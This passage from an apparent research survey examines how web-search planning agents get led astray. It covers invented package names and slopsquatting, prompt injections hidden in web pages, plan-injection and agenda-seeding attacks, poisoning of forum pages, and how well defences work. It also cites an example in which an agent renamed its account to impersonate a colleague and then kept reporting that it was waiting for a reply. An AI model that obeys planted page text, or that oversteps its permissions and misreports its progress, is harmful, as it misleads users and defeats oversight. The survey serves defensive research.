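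Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained an invented package name. This is lower than the rate per mention, so either many answers mentioned no packages or the invented names clustered in certain answers. If they clustered, a task list with one invented name would be more likely to contain another.

These rates are for code, so they don't directly measure how often a planner with search results invents a name. A page with the correct name should help, but a planner that combines several pages may still need a package that none of them mentions.

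Invented package names are hard to identify because some packages have one name for installation and another for use in code. For example, a programmer installs the image-processing package scikit-image but writes "skimage" in the code. Churilov had earlier reported 127 names that all five models invented. When he rechecked that list, he found that 26 were correct names for use in code. The new list has 104 names.

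*Names Can Hurt* (2026) shows the same problem in coding models that run on the user's own computer. Across 385 runs, an automatic checker assessed 823 package mentions and flagged 179 as invented. About half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI. The other half existed, but the checker classed their descriptions as suspicious. One name, "pil", accounted for 36 of these flags. It resembles the name that programmers use in code for the imaging package Pillow. Names that did not exist therefore made up about 11% of all mentions, compared with the 22% that the checker flagged.

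An invented package name usually does little harm. The installation stops with an error because the registry has no such package, and the agent looks for another way. But anyone can register an unused name. In an attack called *slopsquatting*, an attacker finds out which names models tend to invent, registers one, and uploads harmful code under it. The same faulty step then installs that code without an error.

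An attacker who tests one model can guess some of the names that others will suggest, because all five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov found that at least 23 suggested names had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. After his tests, somebody registered one of the invented names and used it to host malware. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of answers that contained an invented name, but the later registration shows that a harmless name can become dangerous a few weeks or months after a model suggests it.

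Publishing a faulty plan would make an invented name harder to trace. If a programmer posts an agent's instructions online without testing them, another agent may retrieve the page and copy the name. The second agent's provenance record would then point to a real page, even though the first agent invented the name. Other plans that cite the page could repeat the error.

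## Instructions planted in web pages

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into something an agent may read, such as a web page or an email, and hopes the agent will obey them. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or the user's computer. A page that appears in a planning agent's search results is enough. Registering an invented package name works only if a model suggests that name, but indirect prompt injection doesn't depend on such a mistake.

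*Not What You've Signed Up For*, by Greshake and colleagues, described the problem in 2023. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake's and Liu's teams with introducing and systematising the idea.

### One stream of text

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, write the information an agent acts on at step *t* as four parts:

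*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is what the user asked for, *d*ₜ is outside data such as web pages, *k* is fixed knowledge, including the developer's instructions, and *h*ₜ is the history of the agent's work so far. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker adds some text, δ, to the outside data:

*c*′ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ ⊕ δ, *k*, *h*ₜ)

The formula keeps the four parts separate, but the model's input often mixes them. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many programs put the developer's instructions and other people's text in one natural-language input, with no reliable way to keep the two apart.

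Older kinds of software can avoid this problem. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database won't run the name as a command even if it looks like one. A language model receives its instructions and the text of a web page in the same input, so it has to work out from a sentence's wording and position whether to act on it.

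Developers can put markers around web text and tell the model that everything between them is data. This often helps, but the model doesn't always respect the markers. It also can't ignore the marked text, because the agent fetched the page to use it.

### Why planners are especially exposed

A planted instruction is harder to spot when an agent is looking up a procedure than when it is summarising the news, where an instruction to install a program is clearly out of place. In search results for how to upgrade PostgreSQL, nearly every useful sentence tells the reader to install, stop, run or delete something, so the planner can't treat a sentence as suspicious just because it is an instruction. It has to judge whether the step belongs in a procedure it doesn't already know.

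A rule against following any instructions from web pages would also stop the agent from following official documentation. A more useful rule would let web pages influence how the agent does the user's task, but not what the task is. This would exclude an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. It would not clearly exclude the "upgrade assistant" in the PostgreSQL example, because checking for problems with a tool is a reasonable part of an upgrade. The agent would probably also have permission to install it, since the upgrade itself requires that permission.

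Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, found that planted text was especially effective when it seemed to help with an open-ended task, because the agent planned its own steps and could include the text in its plan. They did not compare this with planted text unrelated to the task, and the models they tested are now old.

### From the page to the summary

A planted instruction usually has to pass through a summary before it reaches the planner. Khodayari and colleagues tested how often models obeyed such instructions while summarising web pages. They took 100 different instructions they had found on live websites and gave 13 models the pages in four forms, for 5,200 runs in total. They checked each response by hand to see whether the model had obeyed.

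| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the planted instructions most often when the page was converted to plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think this is because the other forms preserve signs that the text is out of place. For example, the HTML may show that a sentence is in a comment or is styled to be invisible. The conversion removes these signs, so the planted sentence looks like any other.

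The researchers warn that the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because those inputs were too long for some models and caused errors. But errors don't explain most of the difference from plain text. Excluding failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and snapshots had a much lower rate than plain text even though they caused few errors. Some of the 100 instructions may also have been missing from the plain text, since removing the code usually removes comments too, so the rate for instructions that did reach the model could be higher than 3.9%.

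Developers of planning pipelines therefore face a difficult choice. Plain text is short, takes little compute to process and rarely causes errors, but it lacks some of the evidence that would help a model recognise a planted step.

Small models were the easiest to mislead. With plain text, they followed 8.0% of the planted instructions, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. They pointed out a planted instruction in only 4.8% of all their runs, compared with 25.1% for proprietary models. This matters for scaffolds that use a small, cheap model to read web pages. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction and still followed it.

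Only some of these results carry over to planning. Khodayari and colleagues counted a failure when the summarising model followed instructions in the page, for example by writing about something else. In a planning pipeline, the summariser can also pass the instruction on to the planner. If a page recommends a harmful tool and the summary accurately includes that recommendation, the summariser would pass this test, but the planner may still add the tool to the task list.

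### Does summarising remove the instruction or its origin?

Some evidence suggests that summarizing web pages filters out planted instructions. SafeSearch found that injections succeeded much less often in the deep research scaffold, which condenses the pages before writing the final answer, than with tool calling. But the deep research tests covered fewer models, and the scaffolds differed in other ways.

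Other evidence suggests that planted text can survive a summary and become more convincing. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) tested whether a planted approval to run a command would survive when a model summarised a coding agent's history. The approval survived in all five runs of every version of the attack. How often the agent then ran the command depended on how prominent the approval was in the summary.

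*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that keep a long-term memory. When a model rewrites a sentence from a web page as a memory, the sentence may come to look like a user preference or a confirmed procedure. Removing suspicious wording from the page doesn't solve this, because the harm comes from the authority the sentence gains when it is rewritten. The unlabelled guideline in Agent S could have this problem too.

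In an email test by the security company Forcepoint, Gibney put hidden text in emails and took control of a summariser's output every time (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). The test covered one system with no safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere.

None of these studies isolates how summarising search results affects planted steps. A direct test would give one planner the original pages and another summaries of the same pages, then count the planted steps in each task list. It would also check whether each planner could still identify the source of each step.

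Without such a test, the best guess is that summaries drop crude commands more often than they drop steps that look like part of the procedure. A planted step that stays in the summary may reach the planner without the website's name, the hidden formatting or the odd surrounding text that could have helped the planner flag it.

### Once the step is in the plan

Patlan and colleagues tested what happens once a planted step is in the plan. They used Agent-E, a web agent with a separate planner and executor, and ran the planner on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They added steps directly to the stored plan, so the tests don't cover how a step gets from a web page through the summary into the plan. The planner reviewed its progress after every step and could change the plan, so it could have rejected the added steps.

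The additions were either unrelated to the user's task or on the same subject. For example, an addition to a cooking task might promote a grocery app. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each aim, based on 15 cases run five times each.

| Attacker's aim | Unrelated addition | Addition aligned with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Steer an opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% |
| Change a factual answer | 0% | 18.7% |
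| Send private data to the attacker | 0% | 35.6% |

Additions aligned with the user's task succeeded more often than unrelated ones in all three cases. The attack success rate for stealing private data rose further, to 53.3%, when the addition linked the user's task to the attacker's goal through steps that each seemed to follow from the previous one. The planner seems to have checked whether each step fitted the task, which stopped unrelated steps but not relevant ones that the user didn't want.

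The low rates for factual answers are only partly reassuring for plans built from search results. GPT-4o probably knew many of the facts already, so it could reject a false claim about which country has the most people. A planner looking up an unfamiliar procedure has less knowledge to check a planted step against, so choosing a step may be more like forming an opinion, where several answers look acceptable.

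In a second test, Patlan and colleagues used 45 web tasks and tried to make agents send out the user's personal details. Without defences, injections through web pages and additions to the plan both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then put markers around web text and added safety rules to the agent's instructions. These defences made web page injections much less successful against Agent-E, but the most effective additions to its plan still worked 46% of the time. Against Browser Use, an agent without a separate planner, the most effective additions worked 63% of the time.

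The markers couldn't protect against the altered plan because the planted text was no longer inside them but stored with the agent's own decisions. A summary could have the same effect if the scaffold marks web pages as untrusted but not the summaries or task lists based on them. Patlan and colleagues did not test this route, and GPT-4o is now an old model. They report that stronger reasoning models seemed to resist the attacks better in early experiments.

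### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often such instructions appear on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches came from articles about prompt injection, so the researchers removed harmless uses through automatic grouping and manual checks. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

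Other searches targeted pages and servers likely to contain such phrases, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions. The table shows their apparent purposes, and some instructions had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
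| Override the AI's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these instructions would not put a harmful step into a plan. An instruction that makes the summariser produce random numbers would spoil the summary, and the agent would probably have to search again. The most relevant are the 13 attempts to steal data and the 157 attempts to make an AI system run a command, often a destructive one (these 157 are included in the first row). The two groups together make up about 1% of the total.

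Website owners also use many of the instructions defensively, to discourage AI companies from copying their pages or to detect bots that fill in forms. In the Common Crawl data, 80.6% of the instructions came from the site's own operator, 17.6% from outside contributors such as people posting job advertisements, and 1.8% from comments and similar posts. Checking that a page belongs to a particular website would therefore not remove most of them.

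People rarely see these instructions. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, and most of the others were hidden in ways such as tiny or nearly invisible text. A user who opened the page to check the agent's source might find nothing wrong. An agent that looks only at screenshots would avoid most of this hidden text, but one that gets a text summary from a search service might not.

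The instructions can also stay online for a long time. Of the copies of the pages from a year earlier that the researchers could find, 65.8% already contained a planted instruction.

The risk per search result differs from the archive-wide rate of one page in 124,000, because attackers try to make their pages rank highly for particular searches, while much of the archive consists of pages that few searches return. The most popular websites had lower rates, so results from well-known sites may be safer than average. The count is also a lower bound. The study searched mainly for known English phrases, so it would miss a planted step that looks like ordinary advice. It would also miss sites that show their instructions only to AI agents. The count therefore probably leaves out the kinds of instruction that would work best on a planner.

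### Signs of malicious use

Google researchers also searched Common Crawl for phrases often used in injections, had the company's own Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a smaller number of malicious instructions. Some of these were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were simple, and many looked like experiments by individual website owners.

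The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google expects the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more useful targets.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live cases of instructions planted in web pages. Forcepoint, which sells protection against such threats, found them by searching for similar phrases. The instructions included attempts to make agents send $5,000, make a donation, delete files, reveal a secret key or refuse to answer questions. Sewani doesn't say that any agent obeyed them or that anyone lost money.

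Some of the ten cases look more like jokes than attacks. One asked for a poem about corn, and another tried to fill the AI's answer with the word "cows". Sewani interprets similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found a lot of repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of the instructions. But people can also copy a well-known phrase from each other without coordinating. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

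### A payment presented as a step

Zscaler, another security company that sells protection, reports a more serious case in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. It found a website that imitated the documentation for a Python package. The site's author filled the page with search terms so that it would appear when someone searched for help installing the package. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed to buy a $3 developer licence to fix an error. The page also showed payment options to human visitors.

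This is very close to how a planted step would enter a task list. The agent searches for a solution to a technical problem, and the page presents the payment as one of the steps. A small licence fee is also more believable than a demand for $5,000. The same attacker had ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that linked to similar websites, so an agent could also reach those websites without finding them in a search.

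Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse the web and make payments. The money wasn't real, and the company deliberately set no spending limit. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

The result shows that some models will make a fraudulent payment if nothing in the scaffold stops them, but not how often, because Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model. A model that refused once might pay on another attempt. Zscaler also doesn't report testing the same page without the hidden text. Some models might have paid without any injection, since the payment request also appeared in the visible text. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than the page listed, so those payments don't show that the scam had fooled an agent.

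Zscaler's second case was a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Hidden text described the fake site as the official one and told AI systems to rank it first. The company asked the same number of models to decide which sites were trustworthy, using three sets of pages:

- When the models had the genuine DeBank site for comparison, none accepted the fake one.
- When they had other sources but not the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one.
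- When they had only the fake site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

A different model failed each time, and with one failure among 26 models, the difference between the conditions could be due to chance. The genuine site may still help, because the model can compare the two addresses. This fits the SafeSearch result that real search results made one bad page less influential. The model may not be able to make this comparison when an attacker invents a product, as in the first campaign, because there is no genuine site.

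### Live pages and laboratory attacks

Published success rates for prompt injection range from almost nothing to nearly certain, mostly because the tests measure different things.

| Test | Planted text | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues, summaries of plain text | Found on live websites | 3.9% of runs |
| Zscaler, agent able to pay | Found on a live scam page | 4 of 26 models |
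| SafeSearch, tool calling | Written by a model for the test | 45.5% of cases |
| Patlan and colleagues, agents without defences | Written for the test and adapted to the task | More than 80% of runs |

Differences in the planted text explain part of the range. Most instructions on live websites are crude, and few were written with a planning agent in mind. Laboratory attacks target the agent being tested, and researchers may tailor them to its task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* also cites benchmarks in which more than 60% of attacks succeeded across leading models. The live results are a better guide to what an agent meets by accident today, while the laboratory results better show what it might face if someone made a serious effort to attack it.

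Patlan and colleagues also used an older model, GPT-4o, while SafeSearch included newer ones that did much better. GPT-5 with tool calling followed none of SafeSearch's 60 planted instructions, though that result is consistent with a true rate of following them of up to about 5%. A low rate can be enough for an attacker whose page reaches thousands of agents, especially if one success yields a payment or a stolen password.

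Prompt injection was on average the least successful of the five risks in SafeSearch, so a page that recommends the wrong step may be more dangerous to a planner than one that contains planted instructions.

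## Pages that change the plan without giving instructions

A page can change an agent's plan without giving any instructions, because what the agent reads early on shapes its later searches. The page can contain a supposed fact, or a supposed standard for judging the options, which the agent then follows up on its own.

Suppose a user asks an agent to choose a backup program and install it. One of the first pages it finds recommends comparing programs on a little-known reliability score. The agent searches for the score, reads more pages about it, and installs the program with the best score. A careful person might do the same, but the score may be meaningless, or somebody may have made it up to sell that program.

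Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, describe this loop for agents that write research reports. In simplified symbols:

*P* = Plan(*q*, *D*₀)

*D*ᵢ = Search(*t*ᵢ)

Here *q* is the user's question and *D*₀ is the first set of pages. The planner uses both to write *P*, a list of subtasks *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. The agent then searches for each subtask *t*ᵢ and finds the pages *D*ᵢ, which can lead to further subtasks. A page in *D*₀ can therefore affect every later search, even if the final report never cites it.

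A detector for indirect prompt injection would find nothing here, because a claim about a reliability score contains no command.

An accurate page can also mislead an agent. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) shows that search agents often take accurate evidence about a closely related question and answer that question instead of the one they were asked. Luo and colleagues report that such evidence lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. A supplier could exploit this with an accurate page that closely matches a buyer's search but describes a product that fails one of the buyer's requirements.

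Researchers have paid less attention to planning than to retrieval, combining evidence or writing the report. Of the 34 primary studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, only nine (26.5%) involved planning, while each of the other three stages appeared in at least half.

### How early pages steer later subtasks

Pan and colleagues tested the loop on gpt-researcher, an open-source research agent, using OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. For each of 25 questions, they wrote up to five documents supporting the same false or slanted account of the topic. The documents had to compete with real search results to be read by the agent.

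A model then extracted 30 claims from each report and marked those that matched the planted documents. The score is the weighted share of claims that matched, where claims about causes and the overall framing of the topic count more than single facts. With five planted documents, the average score was 26.4%. The researchers chose the weights, so the score isn't the percentage of sentences that were false.

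To separate the plan's effect from that of the later pages, Pan and colleagues saved the lists of subtasks from runs with one and five planted documents. They then reran each list with one or five planted documents in the later searches.

| Source of the subtasks | One document in later searches | Five documents in later searches |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

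With the first list, the extra documents made no difference, probably because the agent's searches seldom led to them. With the second list, the score was much higher even when the later search results contained only one planted document. The 29.5% score is about three points above the score for an ordinary run with five documents. Those two setups should be nearly the same, so small differences may be due to chance. The rise from 14.1% to 22.8% is harder to attribute to chance.

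Additional rounds of research did not remove the planted material. With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% across rounds, but more of the planted material appeared as plain statements of fact. A planner would probably find these harder to recognise as one side of an argument.

Pan and colleagues reduced the effect by repeating the user's original question whenever the agent wrote new subtasks or follow-up questions. On ten of the questions, this lowered the score from 38.5% to 18.3% and improved the quality of the reports. They describe their scores for web searches as an upper bound, because the simulated search lacked a real search engine's spam filters and preference for established sites.

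### An invented standard of comparison

Luo and colleagues tested whether planted pages could change which product an agent chose by changing the standard it used to compare products. They call this agenda seeding. They used an offline collection of web pages, which let them control the right answer and kept the planted pages away from real users.

The collection covered 20 kinds of consumer product, such as robot vacuums, with five made-up models of each. For each kind, one model led on three of four ordinary buying criteria, which made it the right answer, and the attacker's target ranked third. A language model wrote 18 harmless pages for each kind of product. In a second version, the product in question had only six harmless pages, to imitate a subject that few people write about.

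The agent began with three queries, then ran two more rounds of two or three follow-up queries each. It then wrote a short report that ranked the products and named a top pick. Luo and colleagues did 3,520 runs in total, including tests of defences, with three Chinese models: Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.

They compared agenda seeding with two more familiar attacks, and each attack could add three pages. The first was generative engine optimisation (GEO), writing pages so that AI systems will recommend a product. The second used the same pages plus a planted instruction. The agenda-seeding pages introduced an invented measure of quality and reported that the target did well on it. They contained no instructions and never called the target the best product overall.

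The table shows how often the agent made the target its top pick, based on 100 runs for each figure.

| Planted pages | 18 harmless pages | 6 harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| GEO | 0% | 6% |
| GEO with a planted instruction | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Without planted pages, the agent chose the right product every time. With agenda seeding, it did so in 80% of runs with the fuller collection and 64% with the smaller one.

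The GEO pages failed even though the agent read them in every run and cited them in nearly all. Most of the other pages contradicted their claim that the target was best. No harmless page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted the claims about it, and at least 96% of the reports in the agenda-seeding runs mentioned the measure.

The agent searched for the measure by name in 72% of runs with the fuller collection and 88% with the smaller one. It didn't always need that search to find the target's supposed results, which the first round had already found in 82% of runs with the smaller collection. When Luo and colleagues allowed only one round with the fuller collection, the share of runs that chose the target fell from 12.5% to 6.2% for the two models tested, a difference that could be due to chance. Repeated searching may strengthen the attack, but an agent that searches once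 before planning, as Agent S does, could also adopt a planted standard.

Qwen chose the target in 47.5% of runs with the smaller collection, Kimi in 30.0% and DeepSeek in 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in all its reports, but the measure seldom decided its ranking. All three models had resisted the GEO pages about equally well, so Luo and colleagues conclude that recognising promotion and judging whether a criterion matters are different abilities.

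The 16% and 28% are not estimates for commercial products. The collection was tiny compared with the web, the search engine only matched words, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning. The products in the test were also fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. With well-known products, the models might have noticed that reviewers never use the measure.

### How the defences did

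Luo and colleagues tested four defences with Qwen and DeepSeek. Each figure in the table comes from 160 runs, half with each collection.

| Defence | Chose the target under attack | Chose the right product under attack | Chose the right product without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
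| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

For *injection detection*, a model checked each new page for text that tried to command an AI system. It caught every page with a planted instruction and blocked no harmless pages, but it flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages. The checks increased the text the models processed by about 69%.

*Query anchoring* dropped follow-up queries whose meaning was too far from the user's question. It reduced searches for the invented measure but did not change how often the agent chose the target. The filter dropped only 39% of the queries that named the measure, because a query about a supposed quality of robot vacuums is still close in meaning to a question about robot vacuums. This result doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' success with a similar idea, because they repeated the question in the model's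 instructions instead of filtering queries, and they tested a different attack.

The *verification prompt* told the agent to cross-check sources and be suspicious of measures that few of them mentioned. It more than halved the attack's success. In a separate test of 20 runs, it reduced how often Kimi chose the target from 30% to zero. But the agent also chose the right product less often, because it often refused to name a top pick, including in 12.5% of runs with no attack. Refusing may be reasonable before an expensive purchase, but an agent that often refuses is less useful.

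*Provenance tagging* is the researchers' own method. It checks whether a follow-up query depends on a named concept that only one website has mentioned so far. If so, it labels the pages first found through that query and adds an instruction that the agent should not base its conclusion on them alone. It prevented eight of the 32 wrong choices and did no measurable harm when there was no attack. Its main limit is that it counts websites, and one person can control several.

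### A few words on a popular page

The planted pages in these two experiments were new, and new pages may not rank highly on the open web. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied an attack they call WARP, which changes pages that agents already read, such as forum threads.

Researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to the open-source research agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a page from these sites that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. An edit to one such page can therefore reach many users who word their questions differently.

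The researchers added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to one page per topic. They edited the search results on their own system, so no real page changed. The table shows the results across all runs.

| Result | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent received the added words | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
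| The report named the invented product or service | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 57% to 76% for retrieval and 38% to 51% for citation. The first range matches the table, but the second is the share of reports that named the invented product or service when the agent had received the added words. Across all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the page and 22% to 37% named the product or service. A report that names something doesn't necessarily recommend it, although in one of the paper's examples Co-STORM "highly recommended" a restaurant that didn't exist.

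The agents usually saw only a short snippet of each page, so 13 words made up a large part of the snippet. In another test, they received full Reddit threads, with a longer addition in up to three threads per topic. The additions made up at most about 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports named the invented product or service.

After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit forums on dietary supplements reported similar attempts. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions based on posts in such forums, and 10% of its reports named a supplement that didn't exist.

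The simplest defence is to block sites that anyone can edit. When the researchers did this with Co-STORM, a model's rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt the rating captures everything lost. A planning agent might lose more, since a forum thread may be the only page about an unusual error. Filters for odd-looking text did poorly because the added text was more fluent than ordinary comments.

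Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial agents without putting false text on the live web. But they found that editable sites made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, compared with 0.4% from OpenAI's Deep Research.

### From recommendations to task lists

All these agents wrote reports, and none carried out commands. The results apply most directly to plans that start with a choice, such as which tool to install, which supplier to order from or which method to follow. These choices resemble product recommendations because the agent relies on other people's opinions to compare the options.

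An agent's choice of program can determine most of its task list. Once an agent has picked a backup program, for example, the next steps are to download it, create an account and give it access to the user's files. The program's own documentation may support each step, so a record of each step's source would make the list look sound unless it also included why the agent chose that program.

The results apply less well to a fixed procedure, such as upgrading PostgreSQL with pg_upgrade. The user has already chosen the product, so an invented standard for comparing products has little effect. A false fact could still add or remove a step, but none of these experiments measured that.

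The WARP questions about cancelling a service come closest. When agents received the added words, 41% to 62% of reports on cancelling Comcast's internet service named the invented product or service, as did 29% to 50% of those on cancelling an Amazon subscription. These figures come from few runs, and they don't show whether the name appeared as a step in the procedure or as a separate suggestion.

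Comparing options explicitly may protect a plan from some planted pages but not others. In Pan and colleagues' web tests, questions that compared methods had the lowest score, 14.2%, while questions about future trends had a score of 35.1%, though each figure comes from only five questions. The agent in Luo and colleagues' experiment also compared products explicitly, but the attack worked by adding a criterion to that comparison. An agent choosing a backup program would probably be less vulnerable if the user had already said which criteria mattered.

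## Whether agents and people catch a bad step before it runs

Even if each step in a task list is very likely to be right, the whole list may not be. Suppose that each of 12 steps is correct with probability 0.97, and that mistakes in different steps are independent. The chance that all 12 are correct is:

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

About three lists in ten would therefore contain at least one bad step. With 25 steps, more than half of them would.

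*Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer questions about code, uses this reasoning to explain why an agent did badly. The agent took 4.8 steps on average and got 25.0% of its answers right, while the same model got 58.3% right with a less agentic method. At 90% accuracy per step, about 60% of runs would succeed. An accuracy of 75% per step would be enough to explain the 25.0%, but the researchers note that they did not isolate the effect of compounding.

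Mistakes in a real plan cluster because one wrong premise can cause errors in several steps. If the planner assumes the wrong edition of an accounting program, every menu name in the plan may be wrong. At the same error rate per step, fewer plans would contain errors than if mistakes were independent, but each faulty plan would contain more of them. With a 3% error rate, the extreme case is that 3% of plans are wrong in every step and the other 97% have no errors.

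*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes models that make more errors once their history contains some of their own. The researchers estimate that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resemble this pattern. They add that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

Feedback from the computer has the opposite effect. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the chance that all 12 steps are right rises from 69% to 83%. Small models may repair far fewer. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model found at least one error in 79% of Qwen3-8B's runs on one tool-use benchmark and 96% on another. Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its erroneous steps. At that rate, all 12 steps would be right 74% of the time.

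### Errors that give no warning

In the PostgreSQL example, the invented option would cause an error message, but deleting the old data too early would not. A missing step can also go unreported. If a plan skips the backup, every later step runs normally, and the user finds out only when they need the backup.

Feedback therefore removes only the mistakes that cause error messages. Suppose half of all mistakes cause one and the agent repairs every one of those. This gives the 83% above, but the faults in the other 17% of lists are all silent. A plan that finishes without an error message may still be wrong, and the agent will find out only if it tests the result, for example by restoring a file from the new backup. The plan may not include such a test.

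Agents also miss errors that do leave evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined the full logs of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. By their measure, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run and came to light much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the underlying error.

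In one example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It used its administrator rights to rename its own chat account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague. Neither action produced an error message, and the agent reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Going back to an earlier state would often not have helped. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

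The study covers only failed runs. It leaves out every run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed, so its figures can't show how often agents notice errors in general. Anthropic's Claude annotated the runs, and the information that a run had failed may have made contradictions easier for it to find.

Developers can ask a second model to check the agent's work, but according to *AgentProcessBench* (2026), these judge models also overlook subtle misuse of tools and factual errors that are small or hidden in long text. A missing condition in step 8 of a long task list is one such error.

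### Good and bad workflows

An agent could also catch a bad step by doubting the plan itself. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models deliberately good and bad workflows for the same tasks to see whether the models could use the good ones and resist the bad ones. They used 30 tasks each from mathematics, programming, web search and software tool use.

For each task, a Qwen model wrote a good workflow and a bad one, each with eight steps, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed both. The first four steps of a bad workflow were vague preparation. The fifth made a plausible mistake, such as choosing the wrong person in a search or treating the wrong record as authoritative, and the last three built on it. The reviewer rejected mistakes that were easy to spot.

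The researchers also tested workflows that start well. In one version, the model received only the first four good steps. In another, it received those steps followed by the last four bad steps. The table shows the scores for web search (BrowseComp) and software tools (AutomationBench).

| Model and benchmark | No workflow | Good | Bad | Four good steps | Four good, four bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
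| Gemini 3.7 Flash, search | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, search | 20.0% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| GLM 5.2, search | 13.3% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, tools | 74.4% | 80.3% | 65.6% | 84.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, tools | 69.3% | 83.0% | 57.3% | 83.6% | 70.4% |
| GLM 5.2, tools | 45.6% | 62.4% | 43.2% | 62.9% | 54.2% |

The study reports how much a workflow changed a model's score, but not how often the model followed a bad step. A model that rejected every bad step would score as well with a bad workflow as with none. The bad workflow lowered the score in all 12 combinations of model and area, by between 2.3 and 43.3 percentage points, with the largest drop for Gemini in mathematics. Good workflows raised the score in eight of the 12.

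With 30 search tasks, each ten-point drop is a difference of three tasks, so any one drop could be chance. The fact that all three models' scores fell is better evidence, although the models shared the same tasks and workflows. They still completed many tasks with a bad workflow, so they were at least partly selective about which steps they followed.

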